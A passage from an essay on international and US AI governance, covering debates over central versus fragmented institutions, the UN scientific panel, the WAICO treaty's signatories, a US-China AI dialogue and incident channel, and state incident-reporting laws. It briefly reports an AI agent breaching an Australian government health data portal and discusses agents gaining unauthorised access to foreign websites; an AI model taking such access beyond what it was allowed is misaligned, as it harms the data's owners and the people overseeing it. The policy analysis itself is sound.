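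Kerry and colleagues prefer what they call a network of networks, in which many bodies keep their own tasks and link up where useful. They argue that overlap provides redundancy if one body fails and creates natural experiments, since some efforts will succeed and others won't. Their model is the internet, which has no central governing body and relies on a loose collection of organisations for its technical standards. They admit that AI raises far more political questions than those standards do, and that the internet's openness also helped harmful content spread.

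One of their arguments relies on Metcalfe's law, by which the value of a network grows with the square of its connection points, but leaves out coordination costs, which can grow the same way. A hundred institutions that all kept in touch might exchange a lot of useful information but have little time to act on it.

Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi also favour working with existing bodies, but for more pessimistic reasons. In *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward* (2024), they argue that competition between states, dysfunctional international institutions and disagreement over priorities stand in the way of ambitious new bodies. They call the present regime complex weak and recommend strengthening its members and the coordination between them. This seems more realistic than creating a new authority, though rivalry between states would hamper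 the existing bodies too.

A less ambitious position is to stop expecting coherence. *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the debate shifted in 2025 from global rules towards incompatible ones in the EU, China, American states and dozens of other places. It predicts that the important decisions will be made where people use AI, such as banks, laboratories, city governments and clinics.

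Separate national rules make sense for many uses of AI. If one country lets banks use AI for credit decisions and another forbids it, the effects fall mostly on their own residents. Separate rules work less well for harm that crosses borders. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal there. Australian rules for Australian clinics would not have governed how an American company tested its agents. The Council on Foreign Relations article also predicts that companies that learn to navigate the differences between countries' rules will shape AI's future, and large companies can presumably afford more help with this than small ones.

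Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compare centralised and fragmented AI governance in *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), using the history of environmental, trade and security agreements. They find that political power and efficiency favour centralisation, while the risk of a slow and brittle institution and the difficulty of combining demanding rules with wide participation count against it. A central body might prevent forum shopping, in which governments pick whichever forum suits them, but a choice of forums can also help an issue progress when one of them is stuck.

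They conclude that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that being locked into an inadequate one might be worse than fragmentation. The UN Security Council is an example of lock-in. It has the same five permanent seats as in 1945, largely because the countries that hold them must consent to any amendment of the UN Charter.

The case for creating a central body depends partly on whether countries can leave it if it turns out badly. Suppose a good central body is worth 100, a bad one is worth 0 and nobody can reform it, and a loose network is worth 60. If countries can't leave, a central body has a higher expected value than the network only if its chance of being good is above 60%. If they could abandon a bad body and return to the network with a loss of 20, that chance would only need to be above one in three. So whoever drafts the founding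 agreement might do more good by adding an expiry date than by arguing over which existing organisation should be in charge.

### The UN, the institutes' network and WAICO

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and does not make rules. Governments and others discuss policy at the dialogue, and the founding resolution set its first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Together the two bodies come close to a hub for information, but they have no authority over any country's AI developers.

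The network of national AI institutes has also narrowed its stated purpose. In late 2025 it dropped "safety institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Members can agree on a common method for testing models more easily than on a common rule about which models companies may release. A member that adopts the method also gets comparable results, whatever the other members do, so free riding is less of a problem.

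WAICO is much newer. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the agreement describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July. By early August, the total had reached 37 in a list from SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026):

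| Region | Signatories by early August | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (including Russia) | 16 | China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia |
| Africa | 13 | South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Algeria |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela |
| Europe | 3 | Serbia, Belarus, Georgia |

Another country has since joined. The Italian newspaper article *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (La Verità) puts the number of founding members at 38 and quotes a Chinese spokesman as saying that China was the first to ratify. China's legislature ratified on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported.

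Russia's government has accepted the agreement too. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date of the Russian decree accepting it, so it may have confused the two. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, where Iranian officials called for an ethics department and for all countries to have affordable access to AI models and computing power.

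Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries and overlap little with the Global Partnership on AI, which mostly advanced economies founded in 2020. The prediction looks right so far. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the original 29, and none appears on SESEC's longer list of 37. Only a few countries on that list, including Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, had joined the Global Partnership.

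The two sides still have some links. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and NAAIMES, so it could share test methods between them. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres, who once wanted a single authority, called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. China's ambassador in Washington has publicly invited the United States to join.

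It is too early to say what WAICO will do for its members. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO's openness will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. In a sense, both could happen, because many members may freely choose Chinese standards if China offers cheap models and training alongside them while other countries offer only principles.

### Washington and Beijing

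The United States and China have also begun bilateral talks. After a summit in Washington in late September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. The two governments did not fully agree on what to call the subject. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying that it "respects the US side's wording", though the ministry continued to use the term "artificial intelligence".

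In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue as established. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), both leaders agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control but does not mention weapons. Neither report describes a formal session of the dialogue.

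The incident channel is probably the most practical part, since both countries gain if a warning prevents them from mistaking an accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that requires companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other. He suggested including cases where AI agents gain unauthorised access to websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

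These thresholds could produce very different workloads. If agents probe a foreign website without permission 500 times a year and cause serious harm twice, Triolo's rule might require hundreds of messages and Chan's only two. Officials who receive several a day may stop reading them carefully. A higher threshold avoids this but may exclude an early incident that would have revealed a fault before anyone was harmed.

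Rivalry between the United States and China limits the rest of the agenda. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said competition had nothing to do with the understanding on military AI. That may be true of a rule that barely constrains either country, but it would be harder to keep competition separate from a safety measure that required either one to slow down its best developers.

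### What overlapping rules cost in the United States

State laws already require some of the domestic reporting that Triolo mentions. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Neither report goes first to the federal officials who would have to warn Beijing.

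A developer subject to both laws can meet the 72-hour deadline everywhere, so the different deadlines add little work beyond what the stricter one requires. Filing a second report with a different office, under different definitions, takes more work. If all fifty states had their own form, and each took 20 hours to complete, a single incident would require 1,000 hours of paperwork. If they shared one 20-hour form, and each additional filing took an hour, the total would be 69 hours. Contradictory rules are worse because a developer cannot comply with both.

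Good estimates of the total burden are scarce. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimated in *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022) that state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year. But in 2019 it had put the cost of a single strict federal privacy law at about $122 billion a year. The two figures cover different things and come from an opponent of strict rules, so they can't show which arrangement is cheaper. They do suggest that replacing fifty state laws with one federal law saves little if the federal law is strict enough.

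States can also reduce the overlap themselves. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after lawmakers agreed, without a federal body arranging it, to changes that brought it closer to California's law. California had acted first and in effect written a standard, and New York found it easier to follow that standard than to start again. Not every state will do the same, since legislators like to get credit for their own ideas.

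In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Successful challenges would reduce the overlap. But unless Congress passes a law to replace the state laws, developers would face fewer rules rather than one common rule, and any protection the state laws provide would be lost.

### Disputes that no coordinating body can settle

Suppose two governments each have to choose a form for incident reports. If they choose the same one, each gains 10, and otherwise neither gains anything. They only need somebody to propose a form. The US-China channel is partly a problem of this kind, and so are the American states' reporting rules.

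Suppose two countries each have an industry built around their own technical standard. A common standard is worth 10 to the country that designed it and 6 to the other. Both still gain from agreeing, but any body that picks a standard favors the country that designed it. Each country then has a reason to found its own body and recruit members for it, which is one way to interpret WAICO. A neutral chair might help, perhaps by giving each country its preference on some standards.

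The American government wants to stay ahead of China on chips, and China wants to catch up. Neither more meetings nor a better coordination hub can give both what they want. Talks can still prevent misunderstandings, which is useful between two nuclear powers, but they won't end the rivalry.

Governments with different aims can sometimes still make a deal. Many of WAICO's members want affordable access to AI, while the Western-led bodies care most about safety and rights. A rich country could offer computing power to a poorer one that adopts safety tests, much like the side payments in Barrett's model. Such trades are easier in a body that covers both access and safety than in a network that deals only with measurement, which has little to offer in exchange. This is an argument for giving at least one organisation a broad remit.

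A rough test for telling the two kinds of dispute apart is whether a government would accept a rule if most others already had. New York largely accepted California's. At the UN, by contrast, the United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing the members of the General Assembly's scientific panel in February 2026, while 117 voted in favour.
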